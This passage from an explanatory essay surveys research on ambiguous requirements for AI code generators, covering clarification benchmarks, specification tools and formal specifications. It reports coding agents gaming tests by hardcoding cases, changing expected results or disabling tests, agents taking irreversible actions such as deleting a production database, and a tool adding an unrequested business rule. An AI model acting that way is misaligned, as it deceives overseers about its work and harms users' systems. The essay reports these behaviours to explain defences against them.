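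On average, the chance that a single program passed every test fell by 7.22 percentage points. The programs also disagreed more often. Yang and colleagues count two programs as conflicting if some test passes for one and fails for the other. Five programs make ten pairs, so if one program differs from four identical ones, four pairs conflict and the rate is 40%. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4's average rate rose from 14.09% for the clear versions to 28.29% for the ambiguous ones. Programs for the clear tasks still conflicted because they can have different bugs.

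The table gives the change in first-try success, in percentage points, for the BigCodeBench tasks whose rewrites people had checked:

| Model | Success on clear tasks (%) | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.24 | −29.14 | −28.65 | −30.12 | −29.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.05 | −8.78 | −0.37 | −5.98 | −3.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 42.80 | −3.17 | +1.71 | −7.56 | +0.13 |
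| Claude 3.5 | 41.22 | −6.71 | +0.24 | −4.04 | −3.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.90 | −4.27 | +0.04 | −10.12 | −2.31 |
| CodeLlama | 6.22 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.59 | −0.49 |

GPT-4's losses look suspicious because syntactic ambiguity, which hardly affected the other models, lowered its score about as much as the other three forms did. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4 lost only 3.66 to 12.56 points. A technical fault seems more likely than ambiguity affecting this one model so strongly on only one benchmark. For example, the layout of GPT-4's answers may have changed in a way the testing software couldn't handle. The published figures aren't enough to confirm or rule this out.

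The possible fault has a large effect on the average. Orchid has 72 such differences, one for each combination of model, kind of ambiguity and group of tasks. GPT-4's eight differences on BigCodeBench account for about 45% of the total loss, and without them the average loss is about 4.4 points. Yang and colleagues also conclude that ambiguity hurts highly advanced models most, but that conclusion rests largely on the results for GPT-4, the oldest model in the test. DeepSeek-R1, the newest, lost at most 4.39 points on the HumanEval tasks.

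### When a sensible program fails the test

Even a correct measurement of the fall would be hard to interpret, because the tests accept only the original reading. One HumanEval task is to return the product of a number's odd digits. In Orchid's version with a missing detail, this becomes "the product of the digits". For 3526, the correct answer under the tests is still 3 × 5 = 15, so a program that multiplies all four digits and returns 180 fails. Nearly every programmer would take "the digits" to mean all of them, so it's also doubtful that this version is ambiguous at all.

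Suppose a model picks the tests' reading with probability $q$ and then writes correct code with probability $p$. If programs for other readings always fail, its score is

$$p \times q.$$

A perfect programmer who can't ask which of two equally plausible readings is meant therefore scores 50%. In relative terms, Orchid's mean fall is 16.25%, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.84. By this rough estimate, the models usually pick the original meaning.

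Models may have seen the HumanEval tasks in training, because the benchmark has been public since 2021. A model that has memorised a task can fill in a missing word, which would make ambiguity look less harmful than it is for new requests. Larbi and colleagues point out that rewording a task may also stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, which would make ambiguity look more harmful. To separate the effect of ambiguity from that of rewording, researchers could add a third version of each task that is reworded but still clear.

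The size of the drop also depends heavily on how researchers rewrite the tasks. Larbi and colleagues also used the HumanEval tasks, and GPT-4 started from nearly the same score as in Orchid, 73.8%. Their ambiguous versions cut it by 39 points, at least three times as much as any of Orchid's did. Some of their wording is strange, such as "three-sided form stretched across a distance" for a triangular prism in an ambiguous version of an MBPP task.

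GPT-4 scored 45.1% on the incomplete versions and 6.7% on the contradictory ones. We can learn little about the model from the second score, because it could pass only by guessing which of the conflicting requirements the researchers had altered.

### Whether models notice the ambiguity

Yang and colleagues also asked the models whether each requirement was ambiguous. About half of the requirements that the models flagged were the ambiguous versions. Answering "ambiguous" every time would have done as well, because the test had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requirements. Claude 3.5 nearly did that on BigCodeBench. It flagged all 164 semantically ambiguous tasks with a precision of 50.3%, so it also flagged about 162 of the 164 clear ones. Some of the flags on clear tasks may have been justified, since Richter and Papadakis found several ambiguous tasks in the original MBPP.

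A model that calls everything ambiguous when asked may still not raise the issue itself. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 419 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each problem. The model could write the program or ask one question at a time, with instructions to ask if it found an ambiguity. If the question matched a deleted detail, a simulated user supplied the answer. Otherwise, the user replied that there was no ambiguity on that point.

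GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete problems but only 41.1% of the shortened ones, although it could ask about the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 48.8% to 38.2%. The shortened problems were missing 1.65 details on average, but Claude asked only 0.29 questions per problem, and 0.24 when allowed to reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions per problem, but many weren't about the missing details. When two details were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of the problems.

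How often the models asked for clarification depended heavily on what kind of rule was missing. Three of the five models that answered without lengthy reasoning always asked about missing rules for numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print. Three never asked about ordering and atomicity, such as whether updates happen one by one or all at once. No model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing rules for comparing items. Some of these categories may contain only a handful of cases, so the exact percentages mean little. The pattern is still worrying for programs like the reminder system, where the order of steps matters.

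Deleting text mostly tests how models handle missing information, and is a weaker test of how they handle double meanings such as the one in "twice", where every word is present. Some deletions may not have created an ambiguity. One problem starts with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations, each adding or removing one card. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. That sentence was redundant, because the stack can't run out of cards before the last operation. The model's program crashed because it started with no cards, which contradicts the first line of the problem. Fang and colleagues present this as a typical failure under ambiguity, but it was simply a mistake, even if the deleted sentence would have helped the model avoid it.

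Newer models do not ask much more. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October with a limit of five questions and 80 complete problems mixed in. GPT-5.5's questions covered 15.12% of the missing details, Grok 4.5's covered 15.98% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's covered 31.75%. More than half of GPT-5.5's questions (59.32%) were about a missing detail.

The two rounds of tests share a score, called TKQR, that rewards early questions. If $K$ details are missing and the model asks $n$ questions, let $h_i$ be 1 if question $i$ is about a missing detail that the model hasn't asked about yet, and 0 otherwise. Then

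$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

GPT-5 scored 0.21 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.16, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.29 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.34. The settings differed, and *CONTRA* kept the models' reasoning effort low, so small differences aren't meaningful. The score is also generous, because a model that asks one good question and then starts coding gets a perfect 1 even if it never asked about two other missing details.

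Models available in late 2026 therefore still rarely asked clarifying questions. Orchid's percentages are less likely to apply to them, because Orchid tested models released between March 2023 and January 2025.

### Requirements that nobody stated

A model that doesn't ask for clarification may still guess well. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They left some out of the instructions and checked whether the model's answers met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

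The models met 70.7% of the unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under some condition, such as warning travellers about the weather. Much of a program's specification consists of conditional requirements, such as what should happen if an address is missing or the mail server is down.

Correct guesses were also less likely to survive a model update than correct responses to stated requirements. When a new version replaced an old one, performance on 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. None of these tasks involved writing programs, but if code generation behaves similarly, a team that relies on a model's usual interpretation of "twice" could get a different program from the same request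 after an update.

### Agents that can look and ask

A coding agent can settle some questions by reading the company's existing code. It could discover that mailings use a nightly copy of the invoices, or that customer accounts have a time zone. But the code may not show how many emails the manager will tolerate, and then the agent has to ask or guess.

Other properties of a task can matter more than ambiguous wording. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed one agent's attempts at 45,769 tasks in existing code repositories. They could predict its success fairly well from properties of the tasks, mainly how scattered the necessary changes were and how large the repository was. The wording of the request mattered noticeably only for tasks of medium difficulty. However, they measured wording by counting features such as pronouns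 with several possible referents. These counts can't detect ambiguities that depend on knowledge of the field, which far outnumbered the linguistic ones in the requirements document that Kamsties and colleagues examined.

Wrong guesses matter more when the agent works directly on a live system. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe an incident that year in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted a company's production database and its backups. They gave agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and worded each task in 32 ways. The agents could inspect their surroundings and act without asking permission.

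When the request named the target exactly and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. This fell to 8.6% when the request used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1% of those runs. Counting these guesses as errors is fairer than in Orchid, because the agents could have asked and some of the actions couldn't be undone. The agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

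How often the code generators asked for clarification depended on the model and the software it ran in. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs with OpenCode, an open-source agent program, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% with Claude Code. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's Codex software and in 10.5% with OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking an explicit option. Most of these models are small, so stronger ones might do better.

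*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models in October on 100 programs based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first interviewed a simulated client for as long as it chose, then built the program without further contact. GPT-6 Astra's program passed every test in 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5's in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's in 60%.

Li and colleagues also varied what two cheaper models knew before they started coding:

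| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna: jobs passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: jobs passed |
|---|---|---|
| the client's first request and some project files | 6% | 5% |
| the same, plus answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| the complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The first row makes guessing look worse than it is. The tests require exact details of how to start the program and what its output looks like, which no programmer could guess, and one wrong detail fails the whole job. Without talking to the client, Luna still met 37.5% of the individual requirements. The gap between the last two rows is more informative, because it shows that Luna lost 26 points through what it failed to find out or understand, even with unlimited questions.

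Across the nine models in the main test, the agents typically ended the interview after the client had fully explained only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the first request. The agents worked out many of the others from partial answers and the project files. When Li and colleagues asked the agents about the requirements that the client had fully explained, 2.8% to 6.4% of the answers were still wrong.

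The agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The lower scores on questions about the requirements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

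## How to specify a task for an AI code generator

Agents seldom ask about missing details, and when Li and colleagues let two models ask questions while coding, both did worse than when they asked everything first. The requester should therefore settle the important questions before the agent writes any code. For the reminder emails, the manager has chosen the customer's clock and the live invoice records, but hasn't yet chosen a meaning for "twice". Suppose the programmer describes a customer with two overdue invoices, and the manager replies that this customer should get two emails, one for each invoice.

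### The completed request

With that answer and a few decisions about failures, the request becomes:

> 1. An invoice is overdue from 00:00, Madrid time, on the day after its due date until the live invoice records show it as fully paid or cancelled.
> 2. On every calendar day, between 09:00 and 09:15 in the time zone set in the customer's account, the reminder system shall send an email about each overdue invoice that has not had one. If the account has no time zone, the system shall use Europe/Madrid.
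> 3. The system shall send at most one email about any one invoice. If two invoices become overdue on the same day, it shall send two separate emails.
> 4. Immediately before each attempt to send an email, the system shall check the live invoice records and shall not send the email if the invoice is no longer overdue.
> 5. If the system cannot send an email by 09:15, it shall send it as soon as possible before 12:00 in the same time zone. If it cannot send it by then, it shall try again the next day.
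> 6. The system shall use the same text and the same idempotency key for every attempt to send a given email. If it receives no confirmation that the mail service accepted or rejected an email, it shall submit the email again with that key. Seven days after the first attempt, it shall stop trying and alert the accounts team.
> 7. If the customer has no email address, or the mail service rejects an email, the system shall not try again and shall alert the accounts team.
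> 8. The system shall ignore invoices that were due before its first day of operation.
> 9. The implementer may choose the programming language, the order of the customers, the way of storing records and the wording of the email. The email must include the invoice number and the amount owed, and ask customers who have just paid to ignore it.

The specification has grown from 17 words to more than 250. Some of the additions follow from earlier choices. For example, because the system stops trying after seven days, the company needs a mail service that stores keys for longer than that. Counting emails by invoice also means the manager doesn't have to decide whether "anyone" means a person, an account or a mailbox, since each invoice belongs to one account.

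Rule 8 covers an issue that didn't come up in any of the twelve readings. Without it, the first mailing would include every unpaid invoice in the company's history, including some that are years old.

Rule 9 lists what the manager has deliberately left open. A reviewer who sees emails going out in an odd order will know it isn't a mistake, and tests shouldn't require a particular greeting.

A sentence is a good place for a decision that the manager needs to check. Other decisions are cheaper to check by machine:

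| Decision | Where to put it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| when an invoice is overdue | a sentence | the manager, by reading it |
| nine o'clock needs a time zone, and an address may be missing | types | the type checker, without running the program |
| two servers must not both send the same email | an atomic step, in which the mail service compares the key and accepts the email | the mail service, at every attempt |
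| recording an email must not delete other records | a postcondition, $\text{sent}' = \text{sent} \cup \{i\}$ | a check whenever the program records an email |
| whose clock, which data and how many emails | tests | the test runner, after every change to the code |

These five tests each exclude at least one reading that a programmer might plausibly choose:

| Test | Situation | Right result | Excluded reading and its result |
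|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | A customer in New York doesn't pay an invoice due on 6 July 2026. | an email between 13:00 and 13:15 UTC on 7 July | the company's clock: 07:00 UTC |
| Data | A customer in Madrid pays at 08:30 on the first day the invoice is overdue. The live records show the payment at once. | no email | the nightly copy: 1 email |
| Count | A customer has invoices overdue from Monday and Wednesday, and pays both on Wednesday at noon. | 2 emails | once a day: 3 emails; once ever: 1 email |
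| Same day | Two invoices of one customer become overdue on the same day, and the customer pays both at noon. | 2 emails | one email that lists both: 1 email |
| Lost reply | The mail service accepts an email, but its reply gets lost and the program restarts. | 1 email | a new key for each attempt: 2 emails |

The clock, data and count tests together exclude eleven of the twelve readings. To run them, the agent also needs to know how a test starts the program, sets the time and supplies the invoices. In *SWE-Clar*, agents that had only the client's first request failed almost every job, partly because it left out such details.

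### Generating several programs and comparing them

A programmer who didn't know about the nightly copy would never have written the data test. Software can look for some hidden readings automatically, by having a model write several programs and checking whether they behave differently. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, describe a tool that does this in four steps:

1. A model writes some test inputs for the request, and the tool varies them, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
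2. The model writes several programs, and the tool runs them on all the inputs. If the outputs agree, the tool treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
3. If the outputs differ, the tool groups the programs by behaviour and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user.
4. The tool adds the questions and answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

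For "Write a function to sort a list of elements", a useful question would be whether the order should be ascending or descending.

Mu and colleagues tried the tool with GPT-4 on 427 short Python tasks. It flagged 140 of them as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. When ten people answered the questions, the share of correct programs rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. That is about 42 more correct programs from about 400 questions, or one for every nine to ten questions. The people answering could look up the expected behavior in the tasks' tests, whereas a real requester may not have thought about the question before.

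Asking more questions isn't always better. With simulated answers, ClarifyGPT reached 78.69%, while a tool that asks about every request, even clear ones, reached 73.77%.

ClarifyGPT can't detect a possible reading of a request if none of the programs it generates follow that reading. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, a request to delete "repeating" connections from a network. The request included an example in which every copy of a repeated connection is deleted. DeepSeek-V3 still wrote 20 programs that all kept the first copy, so comparing their outputs would have shown no ambiguity.

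Their own tool, SpecFix, also uses the examples in the request. It generates 20 programs, groups them by behaviour and chooses the largest group that passes every example. If no group does, it corrects one of the programs until that program passes. The model then changes the request slightly to favour the chosen program over the others, and the tool repeats the process up to three times. For the network, SpecFix added "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote correct programs every time.

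The tool SpecFix changed about 24% of the requirements in two benchmarks. For those requirements, the share of correct programs rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and across all tasks it rose by 4.3 points. Nobody had to answer questions, but the tool may generate 80 programs for a single requirement. With GPT-4o, it also made the requirements in one benchmark 237% longer on average.

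Simply asking GPT-4o to find and fix the ambiguities didn't work. It rewrote 82.5% of the requirements in that benchmark, and the share of correct programs fell from 78.2% to 76.0%.

Most of SpecFix's benefit seems to come from the requester's examples. In one comparison, getting the programs to agree raised GPT-4o's success rate by only 0.9% in relative terms, getting them to match the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. The manager's original request has no examples, so SpecFix would have written the model's most common interpretation into it. The manager could at least have seen that choice and objected. But nearly every program would probably have sent emails about very old invoices on the first day, so neither tool would have been likely to lead anyone to rule 8.

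### Showing the requester a test

People often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to answer a general question. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present TiCoder, a tool that generates both programs and tests and runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. If $p$ programs pass a test and $f$ fail it, the test's score is

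$$\frac{\min(p,f)}{\max(p,f)}.$$

Suppose a model writes six programs for the manager's original request. Three send one email per invoice, two send one a day and one sends a single email ever. One possible test has a single invoice, overdue from Monday and paid on Tuesday at noon, and requires one email. Four programs pass and two fail, so the test scores 2/4, or 0.5. The count test requires two emails, which three programs pass and three fail, so it scores 3/3, or 1. TiCoder would show the manager the count test, because either answer removes half the programs.

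The user can say that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the program doesn't need to handle this input. In another version of the tool, the user types the right output instead.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with 15 programmers, who had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct. They succeeded 40% of the time with a plain list, 84% with tests to approve or reject, and 64% when they had to type the outputs. Only the improvement to 84% was statistically significant. The tests didn't significantly increase the time taken, which averaged between 4 and 5.5 minutes in every version. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen tests that each excluded one or two of the five programs.

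If the user gives a wrong answer, the tool removes every correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the correct output for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in approved it, but half of those who had to type the output wrote 3. A programmer who asks the manager about the customer with two invoices should therefore propose an answer and allow "I don't know" as a reply.

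The tool needed to ask few questions when simulated users always answered correctly. On one benchmark, GPT-4's success rate rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one question and to only 83.7% after five. An earlier version of the tool, in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), needed 1.5 to 1.7 questions on average to find a test that the simulated user accepted. These results come from short, self-contained functions, and most managers would need longer to approve a test for a whole billing system.

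### A library without code

If a specification and its tests are good enough, a library may not need to include any code. In January 2026, Drew Breunig released whenwords, a library that turns times into phrases such as "3 hours ago". It consists of about 500 lines of specification for five functions, 125 tests and a short prompt (Breunig, 2026, *All You Need is Specs?*). The user pastes the prompt into a coding agent, which writes the functions in the user's chosen language and runs the tests until they all pass. Claude succeeded on the first attempt in every language Breunig tried, including Ruby, Rust and Bash.

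*The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) describes a specification that called for rounding up in several situations where three tests rounded down. A reader noticed the conflict within a month. Because the prompt required every test to pass, an agent following it would have had to break the written rule. Anyone who relied only on the test results would have seen no problem.

Breunig never claimed that the approach would work for everything. His original post gives five reasons to prefer libraries with code:

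- Speed matters in a program such as a browser, which needs many users to find and fix slow or faulty code.
- A change to the specification may fix one language and break another. Checking it with 4 agents and 20 languages takes 80 builds. The database SQLite has 51,445 tests, and Breunig wouldn't trust a version that existed only as a specification.
- Developers can hardly reproduce a customer's bug if every customer has different code.
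- Some libraries need frequent security updates.
- A large community finds and fixes more faults in code that its members share.

By March, Breunig no longer thought that code simply follows from a specification and tests. In *the spec driven development triangle* (2026), he says that writing the code raises new questions whose answers belong in the specification. He calls libraries without code "toys" because nobody has proven them in use.

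Larger projects of that period support this. Anthropic spent $20,000 and used 16 agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates the language C into machine instructions. The agents got the compiler to pass about 99% of the tests, but then each fix broke something else. They worked from an existing test suite, which most new projects lack, and Breunig considers writing the tests the hardest part of starting a new project. Newer models might get further, but they would still have to make decisions that the specification doesn't cover.

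Breunig's response is a tool called Plumb. Whenever a programmer saves a set of changes to the project's history, Plumb searches the changes and the agent's conversations for decisions. It asks the programmer to approve or reject each one, then adds the approved ones to the specification. If an agent had decided to combine two invoices in one email, the programmer could catch that before it affected customers. Breunig describes Plumb as an untested proof of concept, and it can't yet undo the code behind a rejected decision.

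### Tools that begin with a specification

Several companies now offer tools that start with a written specification and generate code from it. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, notes that the definition of this method is still changing. In GitHub's Spec Kit, natural-language requirements guide the agent's work. Kiro turns a prompt into requirements that follow the EARS templates, then produces a design, a list of tasks and the code.

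Kiro can also check the requirements before it writes the design. As in the audit of the haemodialysis requirements, it compares several translations of each requirement into logic. If nearly all the translations agree, Kiro accepts that version. If there are a few common versions, it asks the user to choose between the two most common. If there are many, it treats the requirement as too unclear to translate. It also asks about rules that conflict and about situations that no rule covers.

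Kiro's example is a requirement for deleting a property from a rental platform. One of the requirement's five rules removed the record and another kept it for audits. The tool resolved the contradiction and added three rules, one of which rejects the deletion if the property has active leases. That rule may be sensible, but it is a business decision that nobody had asked for, and the model made it "behind the scenes". Users can also let another model answer Kiro's questions. If they do, or if they approve the new rules without reading them, the document will still contain a model's guesses.

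Evidence about whether these tools help comes mainly from their makers and from individual trials. In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Brooker (2026) rejects the common view that the tools bring back the practice of completing a whole specification before coding starts. He works for Amazon, which makes Kiro, and has written for its blog. Böckeler, who works for the consultancy Thoughtworks, asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria, far more than the job needed.

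*SWE-Clar* indirectly supports the tools, because GPT-5.6 Luna passed many more jobs with the complete requirements than with the answers to its own questions. However, this does not show that Kiro or Spec Kit produces complete requirements. A fair test would give the same agent the same requests with and without the tool, and measure both the number of faults and the requester's time.

The right amount of detail also depends on the job. For small tasks, an essay published by O'Reilly recommends a goal, a few examples, acceptance criteria and a list of what the program need not do. It recommends stricter specifications when several agents pass work to one another. It also suggests having a second agent look for ways to meet the written criteria while missing their purpose, much as Gerhart and Yelowitz searched for absurd programs. Once the code and tests exist, the team should delete design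 notes that merely repeat them. Otherwise an agent may follow an outdated description as well as the current one.

### When the agent works towards the tests

An agent that must pass a set of tests can do so without solving the problem. For the count test, it could add these lines to the reminder program:

```
if invoices == [12, 15]:
    send exactly 2 emails
```

An agent might also change the expected result or disable the test. Human programmers can do the same, but an agent may try many approaches in an hour and has only the test results to judge which ones worked.

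The most direct defence is to keep some tests hidden. A hidden version of the count test could use other customers, other dates and three invoices instead of two. The special case for invoices 12 and 15 would fail, while a correct program would pass. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the test files or see detailed results from the hidden tests, because it could use those results to gradually fit the program to the tests.

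Properties such as "no invoice ever gets two emails" also help, because a tool can check them on random invoices, payments and crashes. The tests must still include customers who should get an email, or a program that sends none would pass. Finally, somebody should read the code changes, looking particularly for names and numbers that also appear in the tests.

A hidden test is fair only if the specification determines its result. In each task of SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, an agent gets a problem report from a real software project and must write a solution that passes tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then released 500 tasks that had passed the review, as SWE-bench Verified.

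Even these tasks had many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those audited had flawed tests or descriptions. In one task, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so an agent could fix the problem perfectly and still fail. The percentage doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because the audited ones weren't a random sample, but it means that at least 82 of the 500, or 16%, were faulty after an expensive review.

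Unfair tests are hard to distinguish from cheating by score alone. If a test requires the name `get_annotation` and the description doesn't mention it, an agent that has memorised the name passes, while one that works only from the description fails. When an agent fails a hidden test for the reminder program, the programmer should first check whether a rule requires the expected result. If none does, the programmer should add one or delete the test.

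### Formal specifications written by AI

A proof covers inputs that no test includes, and AI models can now write both the formal specification and the proof. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main problem in making AI-written code reliable is turning what users want into checkable specifications. These range from a single test to a complete description from which a tool generates the program. In his view, Spec Kit's requirements don't serve this purpose because they remain informal, so no tool can check code against them.

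Models can already write useful parts of such specifications. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by models caught one in eight of the real Java bugs in one collection. One system translated the prose of internet standards into a formal notation and generated verified programs for reading 20 data formats. According to a review by Beg and colleagues, models are more reliable at writing single assertions than complete contracts. In the reviewers' own experiments, a human expert in formal methods checked every specification.

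Two benchmarks from 2025 separate writing the proof from writing the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. In *VERINA*, by Ye and colleagues, the models also had to write the specifications, and the best model got only about half of them right. Models have since become much better at proofs, so these figures are out of date, but a proof still shows only that a program meets its specification, even when the specification is wrong.

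Lahiri's method for checking a specification needs only examples with known results. A specification is sound on these examples if it accepts all the right outputs. Its completeness is the share of altered, wrong outputs that it rejects. In the count test, invoices 12 and 15 should each get one email. If $e(i)$ is the number of emails about invoice $i$, two possible specifications give these results:

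| Emails about invoices 12 and 15 | $e(i) \le 1$ | $e(i) = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (right) | accepts | accepts |
| 0 and 0 | accepts | rejects |
| 1 and 0 | accepts | rejects |
| 2 and 1 | rejects | rejects |

The formula $e(i) \le 1$ rejects only one of the three wrong outputs, so its completeness is 1/3. The formula $e(i) = 1$ rejects all three, but it is unsound on the data test, where a customer who paid at 08:30 should get no email. The specification has to require an email only for invoices that are still overdue when the system checks them. A programmer with only the count test would have wrongly accepted $e(i) = 1$.

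Automatically checking a specification can find mistakes that experts miss. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automatic check found the mistake, and changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed it by also requiring the result to include every shared element.

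The examples still have to come from someone who knows what the program is for. Lahiri and Kiro both acknowledge that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct. A second model can check that a formula is consistent and matches the English text, but if both models interpret "twice" as "once ever", the wrong formula will pass the check. To prevent this in the reminder program, the manager can confirm the results of the five tests, which takes no knowledge of logic, and a tool can then check the formula against them.
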